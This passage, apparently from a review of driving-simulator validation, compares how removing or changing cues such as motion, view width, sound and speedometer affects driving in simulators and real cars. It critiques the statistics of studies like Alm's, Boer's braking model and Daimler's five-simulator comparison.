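- They watched recorded video in a stationary car.
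- They kept their eyes closed in the moving car.

The live video replaced the direct view but kept the motion, and the recorded video removed the motion as well. With their eyes closed, passengers had the motion but no view. On average they guessed the speed 5 km/h too low, and their guesses did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

The researchers rejected speed estimates as a measure for improving simulators, even though a video in a parked car did about as well as a real drive. They suggested that people arrive at a figure in km/h mostly by conscious reasoning, while the feeling of moving comes from sensory processes that the figure doesn't capture. That seems right. If people give much the same answers with their eyes closed, their answers are a poor way to judge a display. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of agreement with only 17 people and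 no equivalence test.

### Adding or changing a cue in both settings

It is often easier to add a cue, or make one stronger, than to take one away. The comparison works in the same way.

Blana describes a 1979 study in which Allen and O'Hanlon varied the contrast between painted road markings and the road surface, both for an instrumented car and in a simulator with a black-and-white television screen and no motion. As the contrast increased, drivers wandered less within their lane in both settings. Allen and O'Hanlon fitted a model of this relationship to each set of results and found no difference between the two models. Comparing the settings across a range of contrasts is a stricter test than comparing the effect of a single change, although the agreement again rests on not finding a difference. The study also shows that a basic simulator can reproduce the effect of one visual cue.

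Tenkink, also at TNO, studied obstacles beside the road. In 1989 he had people drive an instrumented car on a test track, along lanes 2, 3 and 4 metres wide with metal posts on both sides. In 1990 he published a similar experiment in a simulator. He told the drivers not to go too slowly and not to hit anything.

The two experiments used different cars, so identical lanes would have left different amounts of room. Tenkink instead adjusted the distance between the posts:

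| | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the car (m) | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| Distance between posts (m) | 2.51, 3.51, 4.51 | 2.40, 3.40, 4.40 |
| Room to spare (m) | 0.68, 1.68, 2.68 | 0.68, 1.68, 2.68 |

In the tightest lane this left 34 cm on each side. The simulated posts were shorter than the real ones and twice as wide. As the posts came closer, people drove more slowly and kept a steadier course in both settings, but in the simulator they generally drove slightly faster and wandered more than on the road. The study shows that people slowed down even for simulated posts, which could not damage anything. But Blana gives no figures for how much they slowed down, so the study supports relative validity only in the looser sense that the effect was in the same direction in both settings.

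A simulator can get the direction of an effect right and still be badly wrong at the extremes. Tenkink and Van der Horst later compared simulator drives on roads of various widths and bends with earlier results from real roads. Drivers slowed down on narrower roads and in sharper bends in both settings. But in the sharpest bends, some simulator drivers chose speeds that would have been physically impossible on a real road.

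Rumble strips give a clearer measure of the mismatch. Fildes, Godley and colleagues tested them in *Perceptual Countermeasures* (1997), in a suburb of Melbourne where the council had laid strips of rough material, 1 cm thick, across the approaches to junctions, roundabouts and bends. Drivers can see, feel and hear the strips. Twenty-four people drove an instrumented car past sites with and without strips, and a different 24 drove past similar sites in a simulator.

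The strips reduced average speed by 2 per cent on the road and 8 per cent in the simulator. At 60 km/h, those are reductions of about 1 km/h and nearly 5 km/h. Fildes and colleagues concluded that the simulator was suitable for testing such road markings, especially for their effect on speed. But a council that used the simulator to decide whether the strips were worth the money would expect four times the real reduction in speed.

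Part of that difference may come from the road test and not the simulator. On the road, the researchers compared places that had strips with similar places that did not, rather than removing any strips. A council is likely to put strips where it already thinks drivers need slowing down. In the simulator, the researchers could control both kinds of site.

The statistics also made the agreement look better than it was. Fildes and colleagues used canonical correlation, which measures how closely two sets of results vary together. They described it as a test of "no difference", but it doesn't account for the size of the effects, and it can be significant even when the two sets move in opposite directions. This happened at the stop sign, where the pattern of deceleration in the simulator was the reverse of that on the road. Speeds correlated at the stop sign and at left and right bends but not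 at the roundabout, which looked unrealistic and made many participants feel ill.

Godley, Triggs and Fildes used the same method in their 2002 paper, with 24 people in the car and 20 in the simulator. They studied stop signs and left and right bends, but not roundabouts. They found that people slowed down for the strips in "very similar ways" in the car and the simulator, but this describes the pattern of slowing along the approach. It does not show that the strips slowed people by the same amount in both.

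The 1997 project included one true ablation, but only in the simulator. A third group of 24 drivers took the same route with the strips visible and the rumble switched off. They drove faster than the group that had the rumble, particularly in bends, although the visible lines still slowed them somewhat. The rumble evidently affected speed in the simulator, but testing whether it matters as much on the road would have required flat painted lines that looked just like the raised ones.

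*A validation study of a fixed-based, medium fidelity driving simulator* (Large, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) reports touchscreen results in enough detail to compare the effects more closely. Nineteen people drove a Ford Focus on the M1 motorway in England, and another 19 used the simulator, an Audi TT in front of a curved screen. Both groups used the same tablet. A recorded voice said a word, such as "animal", and the driver had to press the button showing its first two letters. The researchers varied button size, tablet height and whether one button or four appeared, and used video to time each glance away from the road.

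Drivers looked at the screen for a total of 1.50 seconds per task on the road and 1.17 seconds in the simulator. In both settings, they looked longer with four buttons than with one. Large and colleagues concluded that the simulator had good relative validity, because the effects came in the same order.

The average length of a single glance gives a different picture. With one button, glances were longer on the road, and with four they were longer in the simulator. This interaction was highly significant. The paper does not list the two effects separately, but its test statistics imply them. Averaged over the two settings, going from one button to four lengthened a glance from 0.84 to 0.98 seconds, or by 0.14 seconds. The F statistic, which compares an effect with the scatter between people, was 27.04 for this average effect and 16.54 for the interaction. F grows with the square of an effect,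 and with two groups of equal size both statistics use the same measure of scatter, so

Half the difference between the two effects = 0.14 × √(16.54 / 27.04) ≈ 0.11 seconds

Effect in the simulator ≈ 0.14 + 0.11 = 0.25 seconds

Effect on the road ≈ 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.03 seconds

The extra buttons therefore lengthened each glance by about eight times as much in the simulator as on the motorway. This may be because drivers on a real motorway are unwilling to look away for much longer at a time and deal with a harder task by looking more often, whereas in a simulator they can keep looking. The study can't confirm this because the researchers analysed the number of glances and the total time with tests that compare one factor at a time and cannot detect an interaction.

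Participants also drove faster in the simulator (62 mph) than on the road (55 mph). Large and colleagues think this was due more to a poor sense of speed than to a lack of danger. The tunnel study gives some reason to doubt that, since a visible speedometer did not narrow the gap there. Slower traffic may also have held participants up on the motorway, where they had to stay in the left-hand lane.

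### Why researchers rarely remove cues from real cars

Without the drives in the real tunnel, VTI could have measured how much the speedometer mattered in its simulator, but not whether it mattered more or less than in real driving.

Removing the same cue on the road and in the simulator requires a real road, which is expensive and hard to control. VTI was able to use a new tunnel before it opened, but few researchers have access to an empty road, let alone one they can copy in detail. Large and colleagues scheduled their motorway drives outside the rush hour and abandoned them if the road became congested or the weather turned bad. *Perceptual Countermeasures* says that researchers seldom validate simulated driving tests and tend to assume that a realistic-looking test must be relevant to the road.

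Safety also limits which cues researchers can remove and how much they can change them. On the M1, a researcher with driving-instructor training sat beside each participant with a second set of controls, and started a task only when no other vehicle was close. The team excluded small buttons and groups of more than four buttons, because earlier simulator work suggested that these could draw a driver's eyes from the road for more than two seconds at a time. With such precautions, researchers can compare only mild versions of a cue, whose effects are small and hard to measure. They cannot responsibly run road tests of the most distracting screens, for which a simulator is most useful.

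Even when a cue can be removed safely on the road, it is seldom possible to remove all the information it gives and change nothing else. In a manual car with the speedometer covered, the driver can still judge speed fairly well from the engine sound and the gear. The driver will also notice the cover and may guess that the experiment is about speed. Earmuffs block the sound of the engine, the tyres and the traffic together. When TNO replaced the view through the windscreen with live video, it also changed the sharpness and depth of the scene. In a simulator, by contrast, VTI could switch off the motion platform without changing the picture or the sound.

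## Removing cues from the simulator alone

Many studies remove cues only from the simulator, because removing them from a real car is much harder. Participants drive the simulator with and without a cue, and the researcher compares which version brings their driving closer to driving in a real car with all its cues.

This design includes three of the four observations in a matched ablation. Let R stand for average behaviour in the real car, S₁ for behaviour in the simulator with the cue and S₀ for behaviour there without it. The simulator's two errors are S₁ − R and S₀ − R, and the difference between them is

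(S₁ − R) − (S₀ − R) = S₁ − S₀ = D_S

The road measurement shows how far each version of the simulator is from real driving, but it cancels out of the estimate of the cue's effect in the simulator. The study can't estimate D_R, so it can't estimate the interaction either.

A version of the simulator can also come closer to the road only because its errors cancel out, and the risk of this grows with the number of versions a researcher tries. Blana describes a 1975 study in which Leonard and Wierwille tried to adjust a simulator until it matched a real car. They made eight versions by varying the strength of random disturbances and how strongly the picture responded to sideways movement, then compared each version with the car on five measures. For every measure, at least one version gave a valid result. But one version out of eight may well come close by luck, and the best version for one measure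 need not be the best for another. They also began by discarding versions that differed significantly from the car, so noisy data would have made it easier for a version to survive. A researcher who tunes a simulator this way should test the chosen version again with new drivers.

### Motion and steering

Alm's unpublished 1995 study at VTI is a clear example of the design. Seventeen people drove on a real country road, 7 metres wide, and on a copy of it in VTI's simulator, with the motion platform on and off. Blana gives these results:

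| Measure | Real road | Simulator, motion on | Simulator, motion off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| Standard deviation of speed (km/h) | 6.2 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Average distance from centre line (cm) | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| Standard deviation of lane position (cm) | 29 | 32 | 42 |

Blana gives the last figure for the real road as 29 in one place and 20 in another, but only 29 fits the rest of the results. Alm found that lane position varied significantly more in the simulator with the motion off than in the simulator with the motion on or on the real road, and that the last two did not differ significantly. If the road figure were 20, the road and the moving simulator would differ by 12 cm, more than the 10 cm between the simulator's two versions, and the test should have found that difference significant too.

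With the platform off, drivers' lane position therefore varied by 13 cm more than on the road, and switching the platform on removed 10 cm of that. The test of all three conditions gave F(2,48) = 9.12, p = 0.0004. Alm seems to have treated the 51 drives as coming from 51 different people, because the test has 48 error degrees of freedom, but the same 17 people drove in every condition. This normally makes a test less sensitive, so the effect of motion is probably real. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference in average speed or average lane position is weak evidence that the simulator matched the road.

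The platform's motion did not make drivers' speed steadier. Their speed varied more in the simulator than on the road, whether the platform was on or off. A researcher who measured only speed would have concluded that the platform was not worth its cost.

Alm also asked drivers to rate the simulator's realism from 1 to 7. Ratings of overall realism tended to be higher with motion, but the difference was not significant. The average ratings for straight stretches were almost identical, at 5.7 with motion and 5.6 without, while those for bends were 5.1 and 4.4. Drivers therefore seem to have noticed a difference, but their ratings of overall realism did not clearly show it. Their steering changed by enough to matter in any study of lane-keeping, so asking people whether a simulator feels real is a poor substitute for measuring what they do in it.

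Alm's study gives little support to the claim that motion also reduced nausea, because the p-value for the difference in nausea was 0.12. Alm still concluded that it did, and Blana repeats this as one of the main advantages of moving simulators.

Alm's data fit two explanations of the 10 cm effect. Drivers in a real car may also rely heavily on feeling it drift sideways, and would wander just as much without that feeling. If so, the platform restores a cue that people normally use. Or drivers may be able to manage almost as well by sight on a real road, and need the motion in the simulator only because its picture is worse, in which case the platform is compensating for the picture.

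Blaauw's earlier experiment shows why it is useful to switch a cue off instead of guessing which one is missing. Blaauw blamed drivers' unsteady lane-keeping on the lack of motion. Blana reports that Kappé and Korteling later repeated the experiment in a newer simulator, which used computer-generated images instead of a camera view of a scale model, and found that lane-keeping no longer differed from that on the road. The old images may have been at least partly responsible. Alm changed the motion but kept the images the same, so this objection doesn't apply to the VTI result.

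Other studies support Alm's finding on steering. Jamson (2010), in *Motion Cueing in Driving Simulators for Research Applications*, lists three more studies in which adding motion reduced variation in lane position, and one in which drivers responded faster to a sudden disturbance when the simulator moved. This is probably because human vision detects speed better than changes in speed. The balance organs of the inner ear respond to acceleration directly, so a driver can feel a sideways lurch before seeing its result.

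The evidence on speed is mixed. Alm found that motion had no effect, but Blana reports that Soma and colleagues tested the Japan Automobile Research Institute's simulator in 1996 and found that speeds were closer to those in a real car when the motion was on. With practice, drivers also held a constant speed for more of the time in the real car and the moving simulator, but not in the static one. Comparing the rate of learning is a demanding test because two versions of a simulator that give similar results on the first run may differ on later runs.

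Reymond and colleagues (2001) studied how fast people take bends. A car's sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the bend's radius. On a test track, the highest sideways acceleration that drivers accepted fell as their speed rose, as though they left a larger safety margin when driving fast. The same pattern appeared in a moving simulator. When the researchers switched the motion off, the limit fell less steeply with speed, so drivers left less extra margin in fast bends. The researchers suggest that people underestimate their speed in a bend if they can't feel the sideways push.

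This study provides better evidence than a single average would because it compared behaviour over a range of speeds. A simulator can produce the right average cornering speed even if people in it take slow bends too slowly and fast ones too fast.

### Motion and braking

Braking is harder to simulate than steering along a straight road because the driver should feel a strong push for several seconds, and a platform a few metres wide can't keep slowing down for that long. Engineers instead tilt the cab forward while keeping the picture level from the driver's viewpoint. The balance organs respond to a tilt as they do to a steady acceleration, so the driver feels part of their weight as braking. The illusion works best if the cab tilts too slowly for the driver to notice, but real braking builds up quickly.

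In 2001 Siegler and colleagues compared driving with the simulator's motion platform on and off. *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance* (El Hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues, 2022) reports that motion kept drivers from braking unrealistically hard. Jamson adds that drivers took wider turns when they could feel sideways motion. *An analysis of braking measures* (De Groot, de Winter and colleagues, 2009) reports that five experiments on motion and braking, including Siegler's, all found significant differences in drivers' hardest braking.

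A later experiment at the Czech Technical University in Prague compared braking in a simulator at three motion settings with braking in a real car (El Hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues, *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing*, 2023). The simulator was built around the front of a Škoda. Twenty-four people drove it, but one became ill, so the researchers analysed data from 23. The drivers accelerated to 120 km/h and then had to brake smoothly to a stop line at a railway crossing, with signs 240, 160 and 80 metres before the line. Each person drove with the motion off, at a medium setting and at a high setting, in varying order.

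The motion setting made little difference to average speed or deceleration, but it affected how accurately drivers stopped and their peak braking. At the high setting, drivers generally started braking earlier and slowed more smoothly, as people did in the real car. At the medium setting, they tended to pump the brake pedal in a way that would have been very uncomfortable on a road, yet they judged this setting the most realistic. As in Alm's study, relying on ratings would have misled a researcher, this time probably into choosing the worse of the two settings.

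Even the high setting did not produce realistic braking throughout. Deceleration peaked at almost 10 m/s² in the simulator, compared with about 4 m/s² in the real car. Most of the simulator peaks came below 5 km/h, when drivers stamped on the pedal at the end of the stop. The platform could not convey more than about 2.5 m/s², so drivers may not have felt how hard they were braking.

That limit also made the task unequal for early and late brakers. A driver travelling at speed v who brakes steadily over a distance d needs a deceleration of v²/2d. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, this gives

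From the first sign: 33.3² / (2 × 240) ≈ 2.3 m/s²

From the second sign: 33.3² / (2 × 160) ≈ 3.5 m/s²

From the third sign: 33.3² / (2 × 80) ≈ 6.9 m/s²

Only people who began braking at about the first sign could feel the full force of a steady stop. Those who started later felt only part of it, even with the platform at its highest setting.

The comparison with the real car is weak. It rests on five runs by two members of the laboratory, who drove a Toyota Prius along a disused airfield. They could repeat the task as often as they liked and presumably knew what the study was about. None of the simulator's ordinary participants drove the real car, so nobody knows whether those who pumped the brake in the simulator would have done so in the car. The researchers show detailed braking curves for only three participants, chosen because they illustrated the trends most clearly, and report no statistical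 test of the difference between settings. The study suggests that more motion helps but can't show by how much.

The 2022 paper appears to describe the same 24 people and adds a second cue, because they drove both with and without the warning signs. The table gives their approximate average speed 240 metres before the stop line:

| Motion | Speed without signs (m/s) | Speed with signs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
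| Off | 20 | more than 25 |
| Medium | 10 | 22 |
| High | 5 | 5 |

At the medium motion setting, drivers with signs arrived more than twice as fast as those without, perhaps because they were waiting for the first sign. At the high setting, the signs made no difference. The effect of one cue therefore depended on how much of another was present. A researcher who removed the signs only at the high setting would have concluded that they didn't matter.

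El Hamdani and colleagues regard the high setting as the best because drivers slowed down most gradually. But they did not compare this part of the work with driving in a real car, so the more gradual braking may not be more realistic. The figures also look odd, because a driver who braked steadily from 5 m/s to a stop over 240 metres would take 96 seconds, which few people would do at a real railway crossing.

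In the runs without signs, drivers spent about 18 per cent of their viewing time on the dashboard with the motion off and 15 per cent with it at the high setting, according to eye-tracking. The difference is small, but it may mean that drivers looked at the speedometer a little more when they couldn't feel their speed change. The speedometer experiment in the tunnel used a simulator that moved, and its result might have been different with the platform off.

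In Jamson's own braking experiment, drivers rated motion as most realistic when the cab tilted too slowly for them to notice, but they braked better when it tilted faster. In a steering task, faster tilt helped drivers stay in lane more precisely but did not affect their ratings. Here too, the effect of one cue depended on another. The Leeds simulator stands on a table that can slide several metres, and when the table was working, the speed of tilt made little difference to performance. These experiments did not compare drivers' performance with how they drove a real car, so they show which version makes driving easier, which may not be the most lifelike one.

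The choice of measure can also hide unrealistic braking. De Groot and colleagues simulated a car that braked, released the brake for a few seconds and then braked again close to the line. They fitted a smooth curve to its speed over distance, as earlier researchers had done to detect uneven braking. The curve explained 98 per cent of the variation, so the stop looked almost perfectly smooth. Steady braking makes speed fall in a straight line over time, but a straight line fitted to this car's speed over time explained only 68 per cent of the variation.

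They also found that people's braking changed quickly with practice. Sixty people made ten stops each in a simulator without motion cues. They began braking about 60 metres from the target in their first four stops and about 50 metres from it in their last four. If everyone drove first with the motion off and then with it on, this ten-metre change from practice could be mistaken for an effect of motion, so the Prague researchers were right to vary the order.

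### Why drivers in simulators brake unevenly

*Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior* (Boer, Kuge and Yamamura, 2001) describes an experiment in which six people drove the same road in a real car and in a simulator. They slowed at a nearly constant rate of about 3 m/s² in the car, but braked later, harder and in several separate bursts in the simulator. After the experiment, Boer, Kuge and Yamamura developed a model of the driver at Nissan that explains how missing or weakened cues can produce this behaviour.

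The model assumes that a driver approaching a stop line judges the deceleration needed, v²/2d, and compares it with the deceleration they feel. They press the pedal further if they seem to be braking too little and ease off if it seems too much. In a real car this quickly settles into a steady stop.

In a simulator, people tend to underestimate distance, speed and deceleration, but not all by the same proportion. Boer and colleagues assumed that drivers perceive 80 per cent of the true distance, 60 per cent of the true speed and 40 per cent of the true deceleration. Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 80 metres from the line, and already braking at exactly the right rate:

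Deceleration needed = 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s²

Deceleration that seems to be needed = 12² / (2 × 64) ≈ 1.13 m/s²

Deceleration felt = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 m/s²

The driver feels that the car isn't slowing enough and presses harder, although it is already slowing enough. The two perceived figures agree only when the real deceleration reaches about 2.8 m/s². By then the car will stop short of the line unless the driver eases off. Drivers also react with a delay and, according to Boer and colleagues, press the pedal harder than usual because it seems to have little effect. They therefore ease off too much and have to brake again, which produces the bursts.

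The same errors explain why people brake late. A driver estimates the time left before the line by dividing distance by speed. With these figures, the estimate is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 times the true time, so someone who normally brakes 4 seconds before the line will brake 3 seconds before it.

Switching off the platform would reduce the share of deceleration that drivers perceive. If that share fell from 40 to 20 per cent in the example above, drivers would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to feel they were braking enough. This fits the finding that people brake too hard in static simulators, although the 20 per cent is only an illustration.

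More surprisingly, the model implies that better motion could make braking worse. The perceived figures agree when

s_a = s_v² / s_d

where s_a, s_v and s_d are the shares of the true deceleration, speed and distance that the driver perceives. With the values above, the right-hand side is 0.36 / 0.8 = 0.45. If an engineer improved the motion until drivers felt 80 per cent of the deceleration but left the picture alone, they would seem to be braking too hard at the correct rate. They would ease off to about 1.4 m/s² and then have to brake harder and harder near the line. Boer and colleagues expected this pattern but did not test it. It would help to explain why simulators that reproduce only part of a car's motion sometimes do better than those that reproduce all of it.

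To test the model, the researchers had six men make repeated stops from about 70 km/h in Nissan's moving simulator. The two who were new to simulators braked in two bursts. Three experienced users braked steadily, but they started later and braked harder than the others. The sixth, also experienced, took his foot off the brake partway through and briefly accelerated. The researchers could make the model reproduce all three patterns by changing only when braking begins and how strongly the driver corrects.

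This explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. Boer and colleagues did not measure how far their drivers misjudged distance, speed or deceleration. They chose the percentages partly from experience and partly to fit earlier results, then adjusted the two settings until the curves looked right. They also admit that the experienced users might have stopped judging deceleration and learned to brake hard at the last moment instead. Under either explanation, smooth braking by regular simulator users doesn't show that the simulator is realistic.

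If the model is even roughly right, it also explains why removing a cue only in the simulator can't replace removing it in both the simulator and the real world. The effect of removing motion depends on how badly the simulator's picture distorts speed and distance. A real road has little or none of that distortion, so removing the same cue there could change behaviour by a quite different amount.

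### Removing parts of the picture and the sound

Visual cues are easy to remove from a simulator, because the researcher can leave them out of the scene. In 1996 Kaptein, van der Horst and Hoekstra, at TNO, tested how much visual detail and how wide a view people need when they brake behind a stationary vehicle. Their simple scene showed a straight road with a textured surface but no lines or surroundings, and their detailed scene added lines, houses, trees and posts. They projected each scene with a view 40 or 120 degrees wide and compared the results with van der Horst's earlier study of braking in real cars.

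Blana reports that most simulator results matched those from real cars when drivers approached at 30 km/h and braked hard, but not when they approached faster or braked normally. In the real cars, the shortest time to collision (how soon the car would hit the vehicle ahead if it kept its current speed) was constant across conditions. In the simulator, it rose with approach speed and was longer for normal than for hard braking. Drivers apparently wanted a larger safety margin when they had to judge the situation from further away, where the simulated image contained less detail.

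Kaptein and colleagues found that a wider view reduced the stopping distance (apparently the gap left to the vehicle ahead) with the simple scene and increased it with the detailed one. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the width of the view mattered and the amount of scenery did not. If scenery can reverse the effect of a wider view, it matters, even if its average effect is close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that widening the view changes the gap from 6 to 4 metres with the simple scene and from 4 to 6 metres with the detailed one. The average gap is 5 metres for both scenes, yet removing the scenery changes the gap by 2 metres at either width.

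The researchers could not explain the reversal. Data from real cars don't help much, because no one drove a real car with a 40-degree view or on a road without surroundings. Goggles could narrow a driver's view on a test track, which would supply part of the missing comparison, but researchers can't remove the houses and trees from a real street.

Two other studies in Blana's review varied picture quality. Staplin (1995) asked 79 people from three age groups to judge the smallest safe gap for turning across oncoming traffic, using a television monitor, a video projection and a cinema-style display. The cinema-style display gave the results closest to those on the road, but the displays differed in sharpness, image size and perspective, so the study doesn't show which cue made it better. Reed and Green (1995) compared a higher- and a lower-quality scene. The only significant difference was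 that the change affected the precision of men's and women's steering in opposite directions. The study was small and took many measures, so this one result could easily be due to chance.

The effect of a poorer display also depends on what the driver has to do. If the German Aerospace Center had compared its three displays only at stop signs, which drivers don't need to read, the sharper ones would have looked unnecessary.

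Removing sound has had little effect. Jamson describes a 1975 experiment by McLane and Wierwille in which removing speed-related vibration significantly changed how drivers controlled their speed and steering, but removing sound did not. Later studies found that sound did not change drivers' ratings of realism either. This seems to conflict with the experiments on passengers' hearing in real cars, possibly because those tested how well people judge speed, not how well they control it. The simulated sound may also have carried less information than real engine, wind and tyre noise, so removing it would have little effect. An experiment in the simulator alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

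Researchers can also remove something that the simulator adds, such as the slight delay between the driver turning the wheel and the view responding. This delay occurs because computers take time to draw each image. Hogema (1992) tested a method of compensating for it during a quick double lane change. The method brought no significant benefit, and drivers still performed differently from those in a real car. Evidently, either the delay was not the main cause of the difference, or the method did not correct enough of the delay.

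Even a cue that is simple to describe can be hard to remove properly. A researcher might want to hide the distant road, as fog does. In uniform fog, contrast falls by the same proportion with every further metre, so if an object 100 metres away keeps 5 per cent of its contrast, the road surface 10 metres away keeps about 74 per cent. Lowering the contrast of the whole picture to 5 per cent would hide the distant object equally well, but it would also nearly erase the nearby road, whose texture streams past the driver and gives much of the sense of speed.

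This difference could affect how fast people drive. Jamson cites experiments in which people's judgements of speed in simulated scenes depended on the image's contrast and amount of texture. Drivers could therefore choose different speeds in a faded picture and a realistic fog, even if they could see equally far in both. A researcher who tested only the faded picture might mistake the effect of losing detail close to the car for an effect of poor visibility.

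## Comparing whole simulators with the road

A company that owns several simulators may care less about individual cues than about which simulator to use. To compare them, researchers can put one group of people in each simulator and another in a real car, and give everyone the same tasks. The Daimler study did this with 310 people, more than six times as many as the largest study in Blana's comparison.

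### Five simulators and a motorway

In the study by Klüver and colleagues, each person drove in only one setting, with 50 to 53 people per setting. Most participants worked for Daimler, and their average age was about 50. They tried to stay 50 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 90 km/h. While driving, they did 20 tasks, four versions each of five kinds: calling a contact, tuning a radio, choosing an airport terminal as a destination, entering an address, and using a prototype function that the company kept secret.

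Two of the simulators were really one machine, a dome on a 12.5-metre rail. With the car placed across the rail, the dome could slide a long way sideways. With the car placed along it, the dome could slide forwards and backwards. The other three simulators did not move. The researchers measured how much drivers wandered in their lane, how much their headway (the time gap to the car in front) varied, and how long each task took. They analysed logarithms, but their published coefficients can be converted back into typical values:

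| Setting | Width of view | Lane wandering (cm) | Variation in headway (s) | Time per task (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | full | 16 | 0.12 | 27 |
| Moving, mainly sideways | 360° | 14 | 0.18 | 29 |
| Moving, mainly lengthways | 360° | 17 | 0.18 | 30 |
| Fixed, wide screen | 220° | 20 | 0.23 | 30 |
| Fixed, narrow screen | 82° | 23 | 0.26 | 32 |
| Fixed, seat and dashboard only | 83° | 21 | 0.22 | 32 |

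The moving simulators came closest to the road on lane-keeping, with one about 10 per cent above the road figure and the other about 10 per cent below it. Headway varied roughly 1.5 times as much in the moving simulators as on the road, and about twice as much in the fixed simulators.

Klüver and colleagues compared each simulator with the real car and calculated how much of the variance in the results came from the setting (simulator or road), the task, and the interaction between the two. They judged a simulator to have relative validity if the interaction explained little or none of the variance, and absolute validity if the setting also explained little of it.

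| Measure | Setting, moving simulators | Setting, fixed simulators | Interaction, all simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane wandering | 10–13% | 46–64% | 0.1–2.0% |
| Variation in headway | 30–35% | 51–60% | 0.3–3.0% |
| Time per task | 1–3% | 2–5% | 0.2–0.7% |

On this basis, they found relative validity for every simulator and every measure. They also found absolute validity for lane-keeping in the moving simulators, though they considered it arguable in the one that moved sideways. They considered absolute validity for task time arguable in both moving simulators and in the fixed simulator with the wide screen.

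The lane-keeping results do support relative validity. Drivers in the narrow-screen simulator wandered 44 per cent more than drivers on the road, the worst result of the five, but in both settings entering an address made people wander about 31 per cent more than making a call did. A company could apparently have used its cheaper equipment to find out which task disturbs steering more, and by how much. The estimates are not very precise, however. Most of the coefficients for how a task's effect differed between a simulator and the road have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so a 90 per cent interval extends about 6 per cent each way. By comparison, the phone task changed lane wandering by only about 10 per cent from the average task.

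### What a share of variance can hide

The share of variance that the setting explains depends on how much everything else varies, as well as on the size of the simulator's error. In the sideways-moving simulator, lane wandering was about 10 per cent lower than on the road and task time was about 10 per cent higher. Although these errors are almost equally large, the setting explained 13 per cent of the variance in lane wandering and only 1.4 per cent of the variance in task time.

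The reason is that the five tasks differed much more in how long they took than in how much they disturbed steering. If two settings differ by d on the logarithmic scale, the difference adds d²/4 to the variance. The published coefficients give

Lane wandering: 0.109² / 4 ≈ 0.0030 from the setting, 0.017 from the tasks

Time per task: 0.100² / 4 = 0.0025 from the setting, 0.17 from the tasks

The tasks contributed ten times as much variance to the second measure as to the first, so an error of similar size looked about a tenth as important. If the researchers had chosen five tasks of similar length, the same simulator would have failed.

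The interaction has the same problem, with more serious consequences because it is the test of relative validity. For task time it was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Klüver and colleagues considered it negligible because it explained less than 0.7 per cent of the variance in every simulator. Their coefficients imply these typical times for two of the tasks:

| Setting | Calling a contact (s) | Tuning the radio (s) | Difference (s) |
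|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 15.4 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, wide screen | 19.0 | 20.1 | 1.1 |

On the road, tuning the radio took about 4.5 seconds longer than making a call, but in the wide-screen simulator it took about 1 second longer. An engineer who compared the tasks only in the simulator would have missed about three-quarters of the real difference, even though the simulator passed the test for relative validity and arguably the one for absolute validity.

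Under this criterion, a simulator can score better on relative validity because its absolute validity is worse. For headway, the interaction was almost exactly the same size in the wide-screen simulator as in the sideways-moving one, but it explained 1.5 per cent of the variance in the first and 2.2 per cent in the second. The share was smaller in the wide-screen simulator because headway there was further from the road values overall, which increased the total variance.

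The researchers also pointed out that the interaction usually explained less variance than the residual, the part that nothing in the analysis accounts for. But they calculated these shares from values generated by their fitted model, not from the raw data, so the residual seems to reflect mainly how uncertain the model's estimates were. It would shrink if more people took part. A small study is therefore more likely to find an interaction smaller than the residual, just as it is more likely to find a non-significant one. Here, the interaction exceeded the residual in only two of the 15 combinations of simulator and measure. With four times as many drivers and the same estimates, it would have done so in about ten.

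The size of some mismatches also depends on whether the tasks are compared by ratio or by difference. On the road, headway varied 2.2 times as much during the prototype task as during the phone task, but 1.6 times as much in the lengthways-moving simulator. The difference in variation between the tasks was much closer, at 0.10 seconds on the road and 0.08 seconds in the simulator. The mismatch in task times is large by either measure. An equivalence test with a margin in seconds or centimetres would be more informative than a share of variance.

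### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a cue

Motion, width of view and the car body could help explain how the five simulators ranked, but the simulators also differed in other ways. The wide-screen simulator had a screen behind the car, which the narrow-screen one lacked, although Klüver and colleagues argue that the effect of the view can be clearly isolated because these two simulators differed only in their view. The simulator with only a seat and dashboard had no car body, and it also used an older model of how the car handles.

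The cleanest comparison is between the two positions of the car on the rail, because the car and the picture stayed the same. The dome reproduced 70 per cent of the car's sideways motion when the car stood across the rail and 30 per cent when it stood along the rail. Drivers wandered less in their lane with the car across the rail, which agrees with the earlier experiments on motion and steering. The amount of wandering on the road was between the amounts measured in the two positions.

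The simulated motorway differed from the real one in its traffic as well as its cues. Daimler programmed the simulated traffic never to pull into the gap behind the lead car, but real drivers did. People followed more closely on the real road, perhaps to keep others out, which may partly explain why their headway varied less there. If so, better simulator motion would not remove the difference, but programming the simulated cars to cut in might.

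Age and sex made little or no difference to lane-keeping on the road and in the moving simulators. In the fixed simulators, 55-year-olds wandered more than 46-year-olds, and older women had particular difficulty. The evidence is modest, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 for lane-keeping, but Blana describes a similar result from Reed and Green's phone experiment. A fixed simulator suitable for comparing two dashboards could therefore give misleading results when used to compare two age groups.

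Adding one manipulation can expose a difference that a plain comparison misses. Blana describes a 1995 study by Duncan of the simulator at TRL, the British transport research laboratory. People tried to hold 45 mph on a test track and in the simulator, first with the speedometer hidden, then with it visible, then with it hidden again. On the first attempt, their speeds in the two settings did not differ significantly. On the last, they averaged 46.5 mph in the simulator and 44.8 mph on the track, a significant difference. From the first attempt alone, the simulator would have appeared to convey speed as well as the track did. The experiment is close to a matched ablation, although it tests what people retained after seeing the speedometer rather than the speedometer's immediate effect.

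### Four American simulators

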